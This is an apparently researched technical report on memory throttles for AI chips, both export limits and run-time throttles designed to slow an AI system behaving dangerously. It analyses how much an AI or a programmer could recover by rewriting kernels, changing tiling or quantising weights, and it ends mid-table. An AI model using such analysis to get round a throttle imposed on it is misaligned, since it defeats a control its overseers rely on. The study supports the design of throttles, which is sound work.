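# Memory throttles on AI chips: how much can be offset by rewriting the computation

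## Memory hierarchies, throttles and what counts as an offset

A memory throttle is a deliberate limit on how much data an AI chip can hold close to its arithmetic units, how fast data moves to them, or how quickly the memory returns requested data. Arithmetic units can only work on numbers that have reached them, so a chip with throttled memory may run AI models slowly even though its arithmetic is not slowed. The US government restricts exports of fast memory for this reason, and computer architects have proposed throttles that a chip could switch on while it runs, to slow an AI system that has begun to behave dangerously.

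Two programs that multiply the same matrices can move very different amounts of data, depending on how they order the work, so a capable programmer or AI system could rewrite a computation slowed by a memory throttle to move less. How much speed this recovers depends on how good the existing programs already are and on how little data the computation can move. For some computations, there are proofs of a minimum.

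### The memory of one chip

The Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) announced in 2020, is no longer a leading chip, but researchers have measured it thoroughly and its successors keep the same arrangement of memory. It does its arithmetic in 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), small processors that run in parallel at 1.41 billion clock cycles a second. Each SM has registers, which hold the numbers it is currently using, and shared memory, a scratchpad that the programmer fills and empties. All the SMs share one L2 cache, where the hardware keeps recently used data and evicts older data to make room. The DRAM, the chip's main memory, is furthest from the SMs.

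The capacities in the table come from *NVIDIA Ampere Architecture In-Depth* (NVIDIA, 2020). The latencies and bandwidths are measurements from *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025), with bytes per cycle converted to bytes per second at the chip's top clock rate.

| Level | Capacity | Latency (clock cycles) | Bandwidth, whole chip |
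|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | 256 KB per SM, 27 MB in all | not measured | not measured |
| Shared memory | up to 164 KB per SM, about 17 MB in all | 29 | about 19.5 TB/s |
| L2 cache | 40 MB | 203 to 408 | about 2.8 TB/s |
| DRAM | 40 GB | 566 | 1.4 TB/s (1.555 on paper) |

L2 cache latency varies because the cache is split into two halves, and data in the far half takes longer to reach an SM. The registers hold more in total than shared memory does, but each SM can access only its own 256 KB of registers.

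Any two neighbouring levels consist of a small fast memory and a large slow one. Theorists write S for the capacity of the fast memory, counted in words (single numbers). The data that moves between the two levels is the traffic. The same theory applies to shared memory and L2 as to L2 and DRAM, so it can cover throttles at every level.

### Limiting capacity, bandwidth or latency

A capacity throttle shrinks S. Some data no longer stays in fast memory until its next use, so the program has to fetch it again, perhaps many times. Traffic rises even though the connection between the levels is as fast as before. This can also happen at the outermost level: if a model doesn't fit in DRAM, the chip has to fetch the rest from the host computer over a PCIe link, which on the A100 carries 31.5 GB/s, about a fiftieth of the DRAM's bandwidth.

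A bandwidth throttle makes every byte take longer to move but doesn't change how many bytes the program moves. Its effect is the easiest to predict, because the speed of a program that spends all its time waiting for data falls in exact proportion to the bandwidth.

Added latency is harder to reason about because it does not always slow the computation. A chip can have many memory requests outstanding at once and do other work while it waits. The A100's DRAM has a latency of about 400 nanoseconds, so the chip must keep requests for roughly 620 KB of data in flight to use the full bandwidth of 1,555 GB/s. If the latency doubles, the chip needs twice as many requests in flight, or its effective bandwidth halves.

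Some limits are in place before the chip reaches its user. In December 2024 the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), put new controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM beside the processor in the A100 and every major AI chip since. The controls apply to memory stacks with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The agency's stated reason was that AI models need HBM's capacity and bandwidth. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) explains that regulators can single out HBM because manufacturers make it separately and join it to the processor in a later packaging step. It also identifies a gap in the controls, which covered loose stacks but not HBM already built into a chip.

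A later rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applies to whole chips. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau if their total DRAM bandwidth is under 6,500 GB/s and their arithmetic performance is under a separate ceiling. The bandwidth limit is about four times the A100's bandwidth, which makes it mild by the standards of 2020. But it still gives manufacturers who want to sell in China and Macau a reason to build chips with less memory bandwidth than they otherwise could.

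Run-time throttles work on a chip that is otherwise complete. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) designs four and tests them on a simulated A100. The first closes part of the L2 cache to new data. The second delays each request to the L2 by a set number of cycles. The third spaces out the L2's replies, and the fourth makes banks of shared memory take turns instead of working at the same time. Each throttle has several settings, and the hardware can switch between them in a single clock cycle. The deepest setting leaves an eighth of the normal resource or, for latency, multiplies the delay by eight. Nvidia already ships a related feature on the A100, which can split into as many as seven instances, each with its own share of L2 cache and DRAM bandwidth, so that customers on the same chip do not disturb one another.

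How much rewriting can offset depends partly on when the limit is imposed. Programmers know about a limit fixed at sale from the start and write for the chip they have. A run-time throttle affects kernels (programs that each run one operation, such as a matrix multiplication) that were tuned for the full chip. Such a kernel cuts its matrices into tiles, blocks small enough to work on inside fast memory, and a tile size that suited the full cache may be a poor choice for an eighth of it. Part of the loss could then come from this mismatch, which retuning would fix, though Ma and Forzani argue that well-made kernels leave little to regain.

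### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Whether a throttle costs anything at all depends on how much arithmetic a program does with each byte it fetches. This ratio is its arithmetic intensity, which *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) defines as the number of floating-point operations divided by the number of bytes loaded from memory. The roofline model uses it to put a ceiling on performance:

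performance = min(peak arithmetic, bandwidth × intensity)

On a graph of performance against intensity, the ceiling rises in a straight line and then goes flat. It goes flat at the ridge point, where intensity equals peak arithmetic divided by bandwidth. The A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and its DRAM supplies 1,555 GB/s, so its ridge point is at about 200 operations per byte. A program below the ridge point is memory-bound and leaves the arithmetic units idle part of the time, while a program above it is compute-bound and leaves some memory bandwidth unused. Each level of the memory hierarchy has its own ridge point. To keep the A100's arithmetic units busy, a program must do about 110 operations per byte from the L2 cache, or about 16 per byte from shared memory.

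*EfficientRollout* (2026) expresses the same model in terms of time. A computation takes as long as its data movement or its arithmetic, whichever is longer, assuming the two overlap ideally. The formula omits latency because of this assumption. The roofline is a reasonable guide to capacity throttles, which lower a program's intensity, and to bandwidth throttles, which lower the slope of the roof. It accounts for latency throttles only through the bandwidth that the chip can still sustain.

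Language models run in two phases that fall on opposite sides of the ridge. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel. In decode, it then produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the entire network. Both phases consist mostly of multiplying data by the same matrices of weights, the numbers the model learned in training.

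The table shows the difference for one such matrix. Ma and Forzani use a 4,096 by 12,288 matrix, a shape modelled on the open model Mixtral, which takes up 101 MB in 16-bit numbers. For 1, 128 and 4,096 tokens, the table gives the number of operations needed to multiply the matrix by the tokens' data. It also gives the compulsory traffic, which is the data moved by reading every input once and writing every output once.

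| Tokens processed together | Operations | Compulsory traffic | Intensity | Roofline ceiling on the A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (decode, one conversation) | 0.1 billion | 101 MB | 1 | 1.6 trillion/s, 0.5% of peak |
| 128 (decode, 128 conversations) | 12.9 billion | 105 MB | 123 | 191 trillion/s, 61% of peak |
| 4,096 (prefill) | 412 billion | 235 MB | 1,755 | 312 trillion/s, the peak |

Weights account for nearly all the memory traffic in decode, and the chip must fetch every weight even if it uses each for only one multiplication and one addition. In prefill, 4,096 tokens share that fetch. The arithmetic takes 1.3 milliseconds and the data movement takes 0.15 milliseconds, so the memory is idle most of the time.

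Servers decode many conversations together for the same reason, and for this matrix a batch of about 215 would reach the ridge. Batching does not help with attention, the step that uses earlier tokens, because each conversation has to reread its own KV cache for each new token. This cache stores the keys and values of the conversation's earlier tokens. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains that the attention read therefore stays memory-bound at any batch size and grows with the length of the conversation. Nvidia's H100 raised both bandwidth and peak arithmetic over the A100, but arithmetic rose more, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a larger share of decode is bandwidth-limited as a result.

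If a throttle cuts the A100's DRAM bandwidth to an eighth, the ridge rises to about 1,600 operations per byte, and both decode cases lose seven-eighths of their speed. The prefill case, at 1,755, is still above the ridge, so in theory it loses nothing. In practice it would probably lose some speed, because the 1,755 figure counts only compulsory traffic, which is the minimum. No fast memory on the A100 can hold 235 MB, so a real kernel has to fetch some of its data more than once, which lowers its intensity.

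### Recovered share and reserve

A natural measure of success for a rewrite is the fraction of the lost performance that it wins back:

recovered share = (P_rewritten − P_throttled) / (P_original − P_throttled)

Here P_original is the old program's speed on the full chip, P_throttled is its speed under the throttle, and P_rewritten is the new program's speed under the throttle. A share of 0 means that rewriting recovered none of the speed lost to the throttle, and a share of 1 means that it recovered all of it.

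The measure can easily give misleading results. For a single conversation, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives the shortest possible decode step as the total bytes of weights and KV cache, divided by peak bandwidth. A model of about eight billion parameters has about 16 GB of weights in 16-bit form. If the conversation is short enough to ignore the KV cache, the A100 can produce at most about 97 tokens a second. Cutting the bandwidth to a quarter lowers that limit to 24. Storing the weights in 4 bits each also cuts the traffic to a quarter, which brings the limit back to 97 and makes the recovered share 1.

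But the same 4-bit weights on the full chip would have given about 390 tokens a second, so the throttle still removes three-quarters of what the chip could do, as it did before the rewrite. The rewrite was an improvement that had been available all along but that nobody had made yet. An operator who had switched to 4-bit weights a year earlier would have fallen from 390 to 97 tokens a second, with no such rewrite left to make.

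Prefill can behave differently. A prefill kernel that moves more data than necessary might have an intensity of 400. This is twice the ridge on the full A100, so the kernel runs at peak arithmetic despite the extra traffic. With a quarter of the bandwidth, the ridge moves to about 800 and the kernel falls to half its speed. A rewrite that halves its traffic brings it back to peak. The recovered share is again 1, but this rewrite would not have made the kernel faster on the full chip, so it offsets the throttle in the full sense.

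Whether a cut in traffic counts as an offset depends on which side of the ridge the program was on before the throttle. If the program was already memory-bound, the cut would have sped it up on the full chip too, so the gain is mostly reserve. If it was compute-bound, it may have had excess traffic that didn't slow it down, and removing that traffic is a real offset. For programs just below the ridge, the gain is part reserve and part offset. Halving the traffic of the 128-token case above would double its speed on a chip throttled to a quarter of its bandwidth, but would speed it up by only 63% on the full chip, where it would hit the arithmetic limit.

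The cleanest way to keep reserve out of the calculation is to take both P_original and P_throttled from the best known program for the full chip. This is hard in practice because the best known program can change from one month to the next. Companies that serve models to millions of people pay for every wasted byte, so they have probably already used up the obvious reserves in decode. Less widely used programs probably have more left, and an AI system that writes kernels cheaply could find reserves that no engineer thought worth the time.

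### Three depths of rewriting

What a rewrite is allowed to change determines how much of a memory throttle it can offset and what kind of proof can establish a limit on that offset.

The shallowest rewrite is a reordering, which performs the same operations and changes only when each one happens and where its data is stored in the meantime. Examples include changing the tile size and fusion, which joins two steps so that the result of the first never goes out to slow memory. The relevant lower bounds are proved for a computation graph, which records the operations of one particular algorithm and which results each operation needs. These bounds hold for every possible order of executing the graph, so no scheduler can get below them. For ordinary matrix multiplication, they depend directly on S, which makes them well suited to capacity throttles.

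A new algorithm reaches the same result through different operations. Strassen's method multiplies matrices with fewer multiplications than the schoolbook method and has a different computation graph, so a bound on the schoolbook graph does not apply to it. Only a bound that holds for all algorithms can constrain this kind of rewriting. The simplest such bound is compulsory traffic. If the output depends on every input, and the inputs start in slow memory, any algorithm has to read them all. This limit is severe for decode with a single conversation, because reading the weights once is nearly all the traffic, but much looser for prefill.

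The most far-reaching rewrite changes the function itself and accepts a different or approximate result, as with the 4-bit weights above. Another example is a pattern, supported in the A100's hardware, in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. NVIDIA reports that this reduces storage and bandwidth by almost a factor of two, with virtually no loss of accuracy after some further training. A bound on the original function does not apply here, since the program no longer computes that function. There is still compulsory traffic, but for a smaller input, and the rewrite is limited by how much accuracy the user will give up.

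Whether changing the function being computed should count as an offset is debatable. Ma and Forzani consider the extreme case, in which an AI system under a throttle switches to a simpler model, and call this the throttle's intended effect because the system has become less capable. That seems right if the new model is much weaker, but is less convincing if it is a compressed copy that gives nearly the same answers as the original at the speed the system had before the throttle.

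## What memory throttles cost unmodified kernels

Ma and Forzani, with Lauren Malek and David Wentzlaff at Princeton, simulated their throttles on kernels that programmers had tuned for the full A100. Their results give the original and throttled speeds, two of the three speeds needed to calculate the recovered share. They did not measure the third, the speed after a rewrite.

### The simulated chip and its kernels

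They simulated an A100 in Accel-Sim, which models a GPU cycle by cycle. They varied ten properties of the chip's memory system one at a time, raising latencies in steps to as much as eight times normal and lowering the other properties in steps to as little as an eighth of normal. They measured performance as the inverse of running time.

Accel-Sim can be far off for individual programs. *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* (2025) compared it with a real Nvidia RTX A6000 and found errors of at least 100% on 10 of 143 programs, with a worst error of 543%. Comparing two simulated runs is safer than relying on a single simulated running time, because some of the error affects both runs. But if the simulation is wrong about what limits a kernel's speed, it will also be wrong about how much a throttle slows that kernel.

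The figures may also differ on newer chips. Ma and Forzani expect the same trends because the memory is arranged in the same way, but they simulated only the A100. In *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era* (2026), an older version of Accel-Sim, adapted to resemble the H100, got the cycle counts of CUTLASS matrix multiplications wrong by 46%. That version does not model the unit that moves tiles on the H100.

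Most of the results come from two matrix multiplications. Both use the Mixtral-shaped matrix of 4,096 by 12,288 weights, with 128 tokens to represent decode and 4,096 to represent prefill. The kernel is Stream-K, from CUTLASS, Nvidia's open-source library of matrix kernels. Osama, Merrill and colleagues designed it to keep every SM busy (*Stream-K*, 2023). A conventional kernel gives each SM whole tiles of the output matrix. The decode case has only 96 tiles of 128 by 128 numbers, so 12 of the A100's 108 SMs would sit idle. Stream-K divides the work on each tile into steps that cover 32 positions along the dimension being summed, and gives every SM an equal share of the steps. When several SMs work on the same tile, one of them adds up the partial sums.

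For attention, the study uses CUTLASS's version of FlashAttention, a fused kernel.

### Losses at the deepest cut

The table shows how much performance each throttle removed at its deepest setting.

| Throttle | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode |
|---|---|---|
| L2 capacity (by associativity) | 80% | 3% |
| L2 bandwidth | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory ports | 63% | 17% |
| DRAM bandwidth | 34% | 51% |
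| DRAM latency | 12% | 36% |
| L2 latency | 3% | 80% |

A loss of 80% means the kernel takes five times as long. A kernel that spent all its time waiting for one kind of bandwidth would lose 87.5% if that bandwidth fell to an eighth. Slowing the clock of the interconnect, the network between the SMs and the L2, came closest to this, with an 87% loss in prefill. The researchers set clock throttles aside because such throttles slow all kinds of work on the chip.

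L2 capacity matters in prefill because the SMs share data through the cache. Each of the 3,072 output tiles needs about 2.1 MB of input, so the SMs request about 6.4 GB, although the two input matrices take up only 134 MB. Most requests are for data that another SM has also requested, and the L2 normally still holds it. The throttle cuts the cache's associativity, the number of slots in which it can store a given piece of data, from 16 to 2. New data then pushes out old data before the other SMs have used it, and their requests go on to DRAM. Decode loses almost nothing because it has little data to reuse. Each weight goes to only one tile, and the 128 tokens' data takes up 1 MB, which fits even in the remaining 5 MB of L2.

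Extra DRAM traffic doesn't fully explain the 80% loss. With 16-bit numbers and this tile size, the kernel does 64 operations for each byte it requests. Even if every request missed the L2, DRAM at 1,555 GB/s could supply enough data for about 100 trillion operations a second, or 32% of the A100's peak, so the loss would be at most 68%. The SMs probably also waited longer for each fetch, since Ma and Forzani report longer fetch times and more stalls. A kernel that requested its data earlier might recover some of the performance lost to waiting.

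Another result suggests that 80% may be too high. When the researchers applied the cuts partway through a run, prefill settled at about 1,600 instructions per cycle with the smallest L2 and about 1,000 with the fewest shared-memory ports. The table has these two throttles in the opposite order, and the researchers do not explain why.

The bandwidth throttles slow kernels for simpler reasons. Cutting L2 bandwidth slows prefill because data arrives too slowly to keep the arithmetic units busy. That data then goes to shared memory, which has 32 banks that can normally each handle one access per cycle. The port throttle from *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026) lets only four banks work at a time.

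Both losses are below 87.5% because the kernel had bandwidth to spare. It runs at 37% of its old speed with an eighth of the shared-memory ports, so on the full chip it used at most about 34% of their capacity. By the same reasoning, it used at most 37% of L2 bandwidth and 19% of DRAM bandwidth in prefill.

In the Princeton simulations, decode loses at most 26% of its speed when DRAM bandwidth is throttled. This is surprisingly low, because decode with 128 tokens is memory-bound on the roofline and should lose the full 87.5%. Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2023) found a much stronger dependence on bandwidth in *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference*, which modeled four A100s running GPT-3. Their decode step lost 47% of its speed under a much smaller cut, from 2,000 to 800 GB/s. The decode kernel in the Princeton simulations was therefore probably limited by something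 other than bandwidth even before any throttle.

The L2 latency figures suggest that decode was waiting for individual requests to return. In prefill, an SM has enough other work to stay busy even when L2 latency is eight times normal. In decode, it does too little arithmetic on each piece of data to fill the delay, and performance falls by 80%. Higher DRAM latency reduces performance less, which Ma and Forzani attribute to the pipelining of memory requests. Their table lists this loss as 36%, but their text gives 30%.

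The choice of kernel may be partly responsible. Osama and colleagues found that Stream-K's large tiles did not compete well with cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard matrix library, on small bandwidth-bound problems. They claimed a consistent advantage only above 400 operations per byte, and the decode case has 123. They suggested adding a second kernel with a smaller tile. A better decode kernel would probably also be faster on the full chip, so part of its gain under a throttle would be reserve and not an offset.

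### Batch size, paired throttles and whole models

Servers often mix prefill and decode requests in one batch, so Ma and Forzani also varied the number of tokens from 128 to 4,096 with the same weight matrix. L2 latency is the most damaging throttle for small batches, but between 512 and 1,024 tokens, L2 capacity, L2 bandwidth and shared-memory ports become the most damaging. The roofline's ridge for this matrix is at about 215 tokens, so a wide range of batches should be compute-bound but are still slowed most by added latency.

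The researchers then combined throttles in pairs, setting each to the depth that came closest to halving performance on its own. If the two throttles acted independently, kernels would run at about a quarter of their original speed. Most pairs slowed kernels less than that, because a kernel waiting for one resource makes less use of the other.

A few pairs did more damage together than their separate effects would suggest. In prefill, a smaller L2 sends more requests to DRAM, so slowing the DRAM's clock or raising its latency at the same time hurts more than it would alone. A rewrite that reduced L2 misses would therefore relieve both throttles. In decode, the reinforcing pair is DRAM clock and DRAM bus width, which both reduce the same bandwidth. (The study scores each pair with a logarithm and treats positive scores as reinforcing. Its printed formula gives that sign only if P stands for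 running time and not, as the text has it, for performance.)

To estimate the effect on whole models, the researchers added up the running times of the main kernels in a transformer layer, which are the attention kernel and the matrix multiplications before and after it. They used the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, and left out smaller operations and the gaps between kernels. For the longest prefill kernels, they simulated two billion instructions and scaled up the result, which they found accurate to within 5%. CUTLASS had no kernel for DeepSeek's type of attention in decode, so they estimated its time from the roofline.

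In all three models, the totals follow the same pattern as the two individual kernels. Attention in decode is an exception, as it is limited by DRAM bandwidth and much less sensitive to L2 latency, but it takes so little of the total time that the matrix multiplications determine the totals.

That share is surprisingly small given how much data attention reads. For each layer of Llama-3-70B, a decode step with the study's dimensions reads a little under 2 GB of weights and about 1.1 GB of KV cache, for 128 conversations averaging 2,048 tokens each. Attention can be a minor part of the running time only if the matrix multiplications use DRAM bandwidth much less efficiently than attention does, which is consistent with the 26% ceiling above. If the matrix multiplications were more efficient, attention would take a larger share of decode time, and a latency throttle would probably slow the model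 less than the study predicts.

The researchers also ran six programs from Nvidia's CUDA samples, covering scientific computing, format conversion and graphics. The throttles slowed nearly all of them far less than the language-model kernels. The main exception was FDTD3d, a grid simulation that relies on shared memory and slowed down under the port throttle. Switching off SMs, by contrast, slowed almost everything. But six sample programs at their default sizes are weak evidence about all non-AI computing. A large simulation that reused data throughout the L2 would presumably slow down if the L2 were smaller, just as prefill does.

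### How far the kernels adapt

Ma and Forzani argue that rewriting the computation would gain little because Stream-K and FlashAttention already adapt through tiling and load balancing. They write that after a cut, the throttled resource becomes the main bottleneck and the remaining room for optimisation is "marginal". They define an AI system's capability by both its speed and the quality of its output, so they count a throttle as a success whether the system slows down or switches to a weaker model.

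The kernels adapt mainly to the shape of the problem. Before each multiplication, Stream-K chooses how many groups of threads to launch. Osama and colleagues describe a formula that bases this choice on the matrix dimensions and a few constants, which programmers measure once for each type of chip and build into the library. The formula does not account for a cache that has shrunk since those measurements. Load balancing does not address a memory throttle either, because it gives every SM the same amount of work but does not reduce the data that the work requires.

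The tile size appears to have stayed the same throughout. Ma and Forzani name only one, 128×128×32, and report no run in which they changed it after a cut. They say it is near-optimal on "various hardware configurations" but give no measurements. Osama and colleagues had chosen it as the smallest tile that reached 99% of peak arithmetic on an unthrottled A100. That rule is sensible when the L2 can supply all the data the tile needs, but a larger tile may be better when it can't.

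CUTLASS also offers a 128×256 tile, which needs 25% less data from the L2 for the same arithmetic. If L2 bandwidth were the only limit on the throttled prefill kernel, the larger tile would raise its speed from 34% to about 45% of the original, for a recovered share of about 0.17. This speedup would be a real offset, because the larger tile would gain almost nothing on the full chip, where the smaller tile already reaches 99% of peak. The modest size of the offset gives some support to the claim that little room remains.

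The order in which tiles are computed could matter more when the throttle is on L2 capacity. The 108 SMs work on about 108 output tiles at a time. If they go row by row, those tiles fill one row of 96 and part of the next and need about 103 MB of input, whereas a block of 9 by 12 tiles needs only 22 MB. The study does not report which order it used or whether it tried another, and Osama and colleagues left cache-aware orders to future work. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *TileSight*, predicted L2 hit rates on the A100 and three newer GPUs to within about one percentage point from how a kernel arranges its tiles, so the arrangement does affect L2 hit rates.

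Programmers also routinely change kernel settings such as tile size. NVIDIA's *efficient gemm*, a page of the CUTLASS documentation, invites programmers to tune tile dimensions to the processor. The AI system in *CUDA-L2* (2025) chooses tile size, tile order and the number of pipeline stages automatically. The gains from this retuning have varied from kernel to kernel.

Zhang and colleagues, who include Wentzlaff, come closest to testing retuning after a capacity cut. Their model searches again for the fastest tiling and schedule for every chip design it evaluates. Increasing the L2 from 10 to 40 MB made GPT-3's prefill only 11.8% faster, so a cut to a quarter of the A100's L2 would reduce prefill speed by about 11% once the software had adjusted. Retuning does not explain the whole gap between 11% and 80%, because the 80% is for a deeper cut, to an eighth, and Ma and Forzani found that the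 loss from L2 capacity begins at a threshold. Zhang and colleagues' model also treats the L2 as memory that the program controls directly, which avoids the evictions that a real cache makes when too many addresses compete for the same slots. Still, it estimated GPT-3 prefill times on real A100s to within 1%, and its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a smaller L2 must greatly reduce performance whatever the software does.

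Ma and Forzani report no runs at lower numerical precision or with a different multiplication algorithm. They claim that rewriting would gain little. Their results give this claim some support for rewrites that only reorder operations, mostly in prefill under a bandwidth throttle, but none for rewrites that change the operations or the precision. Theory may support the claim about reordering more strongly, depending on how close a tiled kernel's memory traffic already is to the minimum possible for any order of the same operations.

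## Lower bounds on data movement in matrix multiplication

Theorists have worked out almost exactly the minimum data movement for ordinary matrix multiplication, which computes every product in the schoolbook definition. The result supports Ma and Forzani's claim about reordering for some throttles and weakens it for others.

### The red-blue pebble game

Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*, modelled data movement as a game on a computation graph. The graph has a vertex for every input and every operation, and arrows run to each operation from the values it needs. A red pebble on a vertex means that its value is in fast memory, and a blue pebble means that it is in slow memory. The player has S red pebbles and an unlimited supply of blue ones. At the start, every input has a blue pebble. The game ends when every output has one. There are four legal moves:

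- **Input:** put a red pebble on a vertex that has a blue one. This reads a value from slow memory.
- **Output:** put a blue pebble on a vertex that has a red one. This writes a value to slow memory.
- **Compute:** put a red pebble on a vertex if all the vertices with arrows into it have red pebbles.
- **Delete:** remove any pebble.

Only input and output moves count as traffic. The question is how few of them a player needs.

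Böhnlein, Papp and Yzelman (2024), in *Red-Blue Pebbling with Multiple Processors*, give a small example that amounts to adding eight numbers in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs until one remains. With three red pebbles, the player can't hold the first sum while computing the second, so it has to be written to slow memory and read back later. In their play this happens three times, adding six moves to the eight that read the inputs and the one that writes the answer, for a total of 15. With four red pebbles, 11 moves are enough. With five, only the nine compulsory moves remain, so more pebbles don't help.

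The game does not count arithmetic, and the player may compute a value, delete it and compute it again later. A bound proved in this game therefore also holds for programs that recompute values to save memory. The player also decides exactly what stays in fast memory, which a programmer can do with a scratchpad but not with a cache.

Kwasniewski, Ben-Nun and colleagues (2021) note in *Pebbles, Graphs, and a Pinch of Combinatorics* that finding the best play is PSPACE-complete in general, and theorists believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Böhnlein and his co-authors proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can get within a fixed factor of the minimum traffic on every graph. But the game remains in use because some graphs are regular enough to yield a bound without a search. *The Impact of Partial Computations on the Red-Blue Pebble Game* (2025) calls the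 game one of the prominent tools for studying data movement.

### Cutting a run into phases

Hong and Kung found a counting argument that applies to every possible play. They divide any complete play into phases of exactly S transfers each, though the last phase may have fewer. Fast memory holds at most S values when a phase begins, and at most S more arrive before it ends, so the phase's computations depend on at most 2S values from outside it. At most 2S of its results can remain available afterward, because each must either still be in fast memory when the phase ends or have been written to slow memory during it.

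Suppose that no phase can do more than F operations under these limits. A graph with V operations then needs at least V/F phases, so

traffic ≥ S × (V/F − 1)

where the 1 allows for the shorter last phase.

For matrix multiplication, the remaining step is to find F. Multiplying an m × k matrix A by a k × n matrix B takes mnk multiplications, and each output is the sum of k products. Suppose a phase has W entries of A and B available and contributes to at most W outputs. Hong and Kung divided the rows of A into those with at least √W available entries and those with fewer.

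There are at most √W fuller rows. Each available entry of B takes part in only one product per row, so these rows yield at most W × √W products. In the emptier rows, each output receives at most √W products, so W outputs also yield at most W × √W products.

When W is 2S, each phase does at most a constant multiple of S^(3/2) multiplications. The n³ multiplications for two n by n matrices therefore need at least on the order of n³/S^(3/2) phases. Each phase involves S transfers, so the total traffic is at least on the order of n³/√S.

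The square root arises because multiplying two blocks of side t takes t³ multiplications but involves only about t² numbers, so each number is used about t times. Quadrupling the memory doubles the side of the block that fits, and so doubles the number of times a program can use each number it fetches.

### The tight bound and the tile that reaches it

A bound known only up to a constant factor is not much help in judging a throttle, because a factor of five would decide whether a kernel has room to improve. Smith, Lowery and colleagues (2016), in *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication*, found the constant by treating each multiplication as a point in a three-dimensional grid. The point's projections onto the three coordinate planes identify the entry of A, the entry of B and the running sum that the multiplication needs. By a theorem of Loomis and Whitney, a set of points with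 projections of sizes N_A, N_B and N_C contains at most √(N_A × N_B × N_C) points.

If a phase includes R reads, the three shadows add up to at most S + R. The product is largest when they are equal, so F is ((S + R)/3)^(3/2). Earlier proofs had fixed R at S, which gives a bound of about 1.84 mnk/√S. Smith and his co-authors left R free and found that the strongest bound comes from R = 2S. In that case F is exactly S^(3/2), and for a multiplication that adds its result to an existing matrix,

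reads ≥ 2S × (mnk/S^(3/2) − 1) = 2mnk/√S − 2S

The bound counts only reads, so it applies even to a throttle that slows replies from the L2 but not writes. A program can't avoid it by writing more.

Kwasniewski, Kabić and colleagues (2019), in *Red-Blue Pebbling Revisited*, tightened the smaller terms. For a plain product of two matrices, when none of the three matrices fits in fast memory,

traffic ≥ 2mnk/√S + mn

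The mn is the cost of writing out the result. The bound does not cover methods such as Strassen's.

A simple tiling almost reaches the lower bound. The program keeps a t-by-t tile of the output in fast memory as running sums. It reads t entries from a column of A and t from a row of B, multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, and adds the t² products to the running sums. After k steps the tile is complete, and the program writes it out and starts the next. Each step reads 2t words, so computing all the tiles takes 2mnk/t reads. The tile and the 2t input entries must fit in fast memory at the same time, which limits t to √(S + 1) − 1, just under the ideal √S. According to Kwasniewski and colleagues, a slightly better version exceeds the bound by 0.03% with 10 MB of fast memory.

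So once the tile is well chosen, reordering the computation cannot further reduce the data moved between two levels of memory. Real libraries have sometimes moved much more data than the minimum. COSMA, which Kwasniewski's team built from this tiling to run on up to 18,432 processor cores, was on average 2.2 times as fast as the established libraries. However, much of the traffic in that setting is between machines, and libraries for a single chip have been tuned more.

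A kernel can be near the minimum data movement at one level of a chip's memory and far from it at another. Smith and colleagues found that Goto's algorithm, the basis of several fast libraries for ordinary processors, is nearly optimal for the L2 cache, where it keeps a roughly square block, but far from optimal for the L3, where it keeps a long, thin panel. A panel of 256 by 4,096 numbers takes up as much room as a square of 1,024 by 1,024 but causes about twice the traffic. Nobody had needed to fix this because main memory was fast enough. If a throttle slowed main memory, using a squarer block in the L3 would offset some of the slowdown.

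### Exchanging capacity for bandwidth

The main term of the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the capacity S, so cutting capacity by a factor of c multiplies the term by √c. An eightfold cut in capacity multiplies it by about 2.8, while an eightfold cut in bandwidth makes the same traffic take eight times as long.

Offsetting a cut in bandwidth takes a large increase in fast memory. In *Memory Requirements for Balanced Computer Architectures*, Kung (1985) called a processor balanced when it spends as long on arithmetic as on transfers. He asked how much fast memory a processor would need to stay balanced if its arithmetic became α times as fast and its bandwidth stayed the same. Cutting bandwidth by a factor of α poses the same problem. The table uses the growth rates Kung listed in the 1986 version and ignores constant factors.

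| Computation | Fast memory needed to restore balance | Example: 1 million words, bandwidth halved |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | α² × S | 4 million words |
| Simulation on a d-dimensional grid | α^d × S | 8 million words in three dimensions |
| Fourier transform, sorting | S^α | 1 trillion words |
| Matrix times vector | no amount is enough | none |

A balanced matrix multiplication that lost seven-eighths of its bandwidth would need 64 times as much fast memory to regain its speed. Rewriting the computation can't add memory, so reordering can offset a bandwidth throttle only if the kernel had spare bandwidth or was using its fast memory poorly beforehand.

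No amount of fast memory helps with multiplying a matrix by a vector, because nearly all the traffic is compulsory for any algorithm. Hong and Kung's lower bound for this case is much smaller, on the order of mn/S, but only because they let the program generate the matrix as it runs, which a language model can't do with learned weights.

In the Princeton simulations, an eightfold cut in L2 capacity reduced prefill performance by 80%, while an eightfold cut in DRAM bandwidth reduced it by 34%. By the exchange rate above, the capacity cut should have hurt less, since both cuts act on the traffic between the L2 and DRAM.

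### Worked example: an L2 cut from 40 MB to 5 MB

The calculations in this example and the next are new. They combine the theorem with the A100's specifications.

In the simulated prefill case, m is 4,096 tokens, n is 12,288 and k is 4,096, so the product takes about 206 billion multiplications. With 16-bit numbers, S is about 21 million words for the full L2 and 2.6 million for the throttled one.

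| | 40 MB L2 | 5 MB L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main term, 2mnk/√S | 180 MB | 509 MB |
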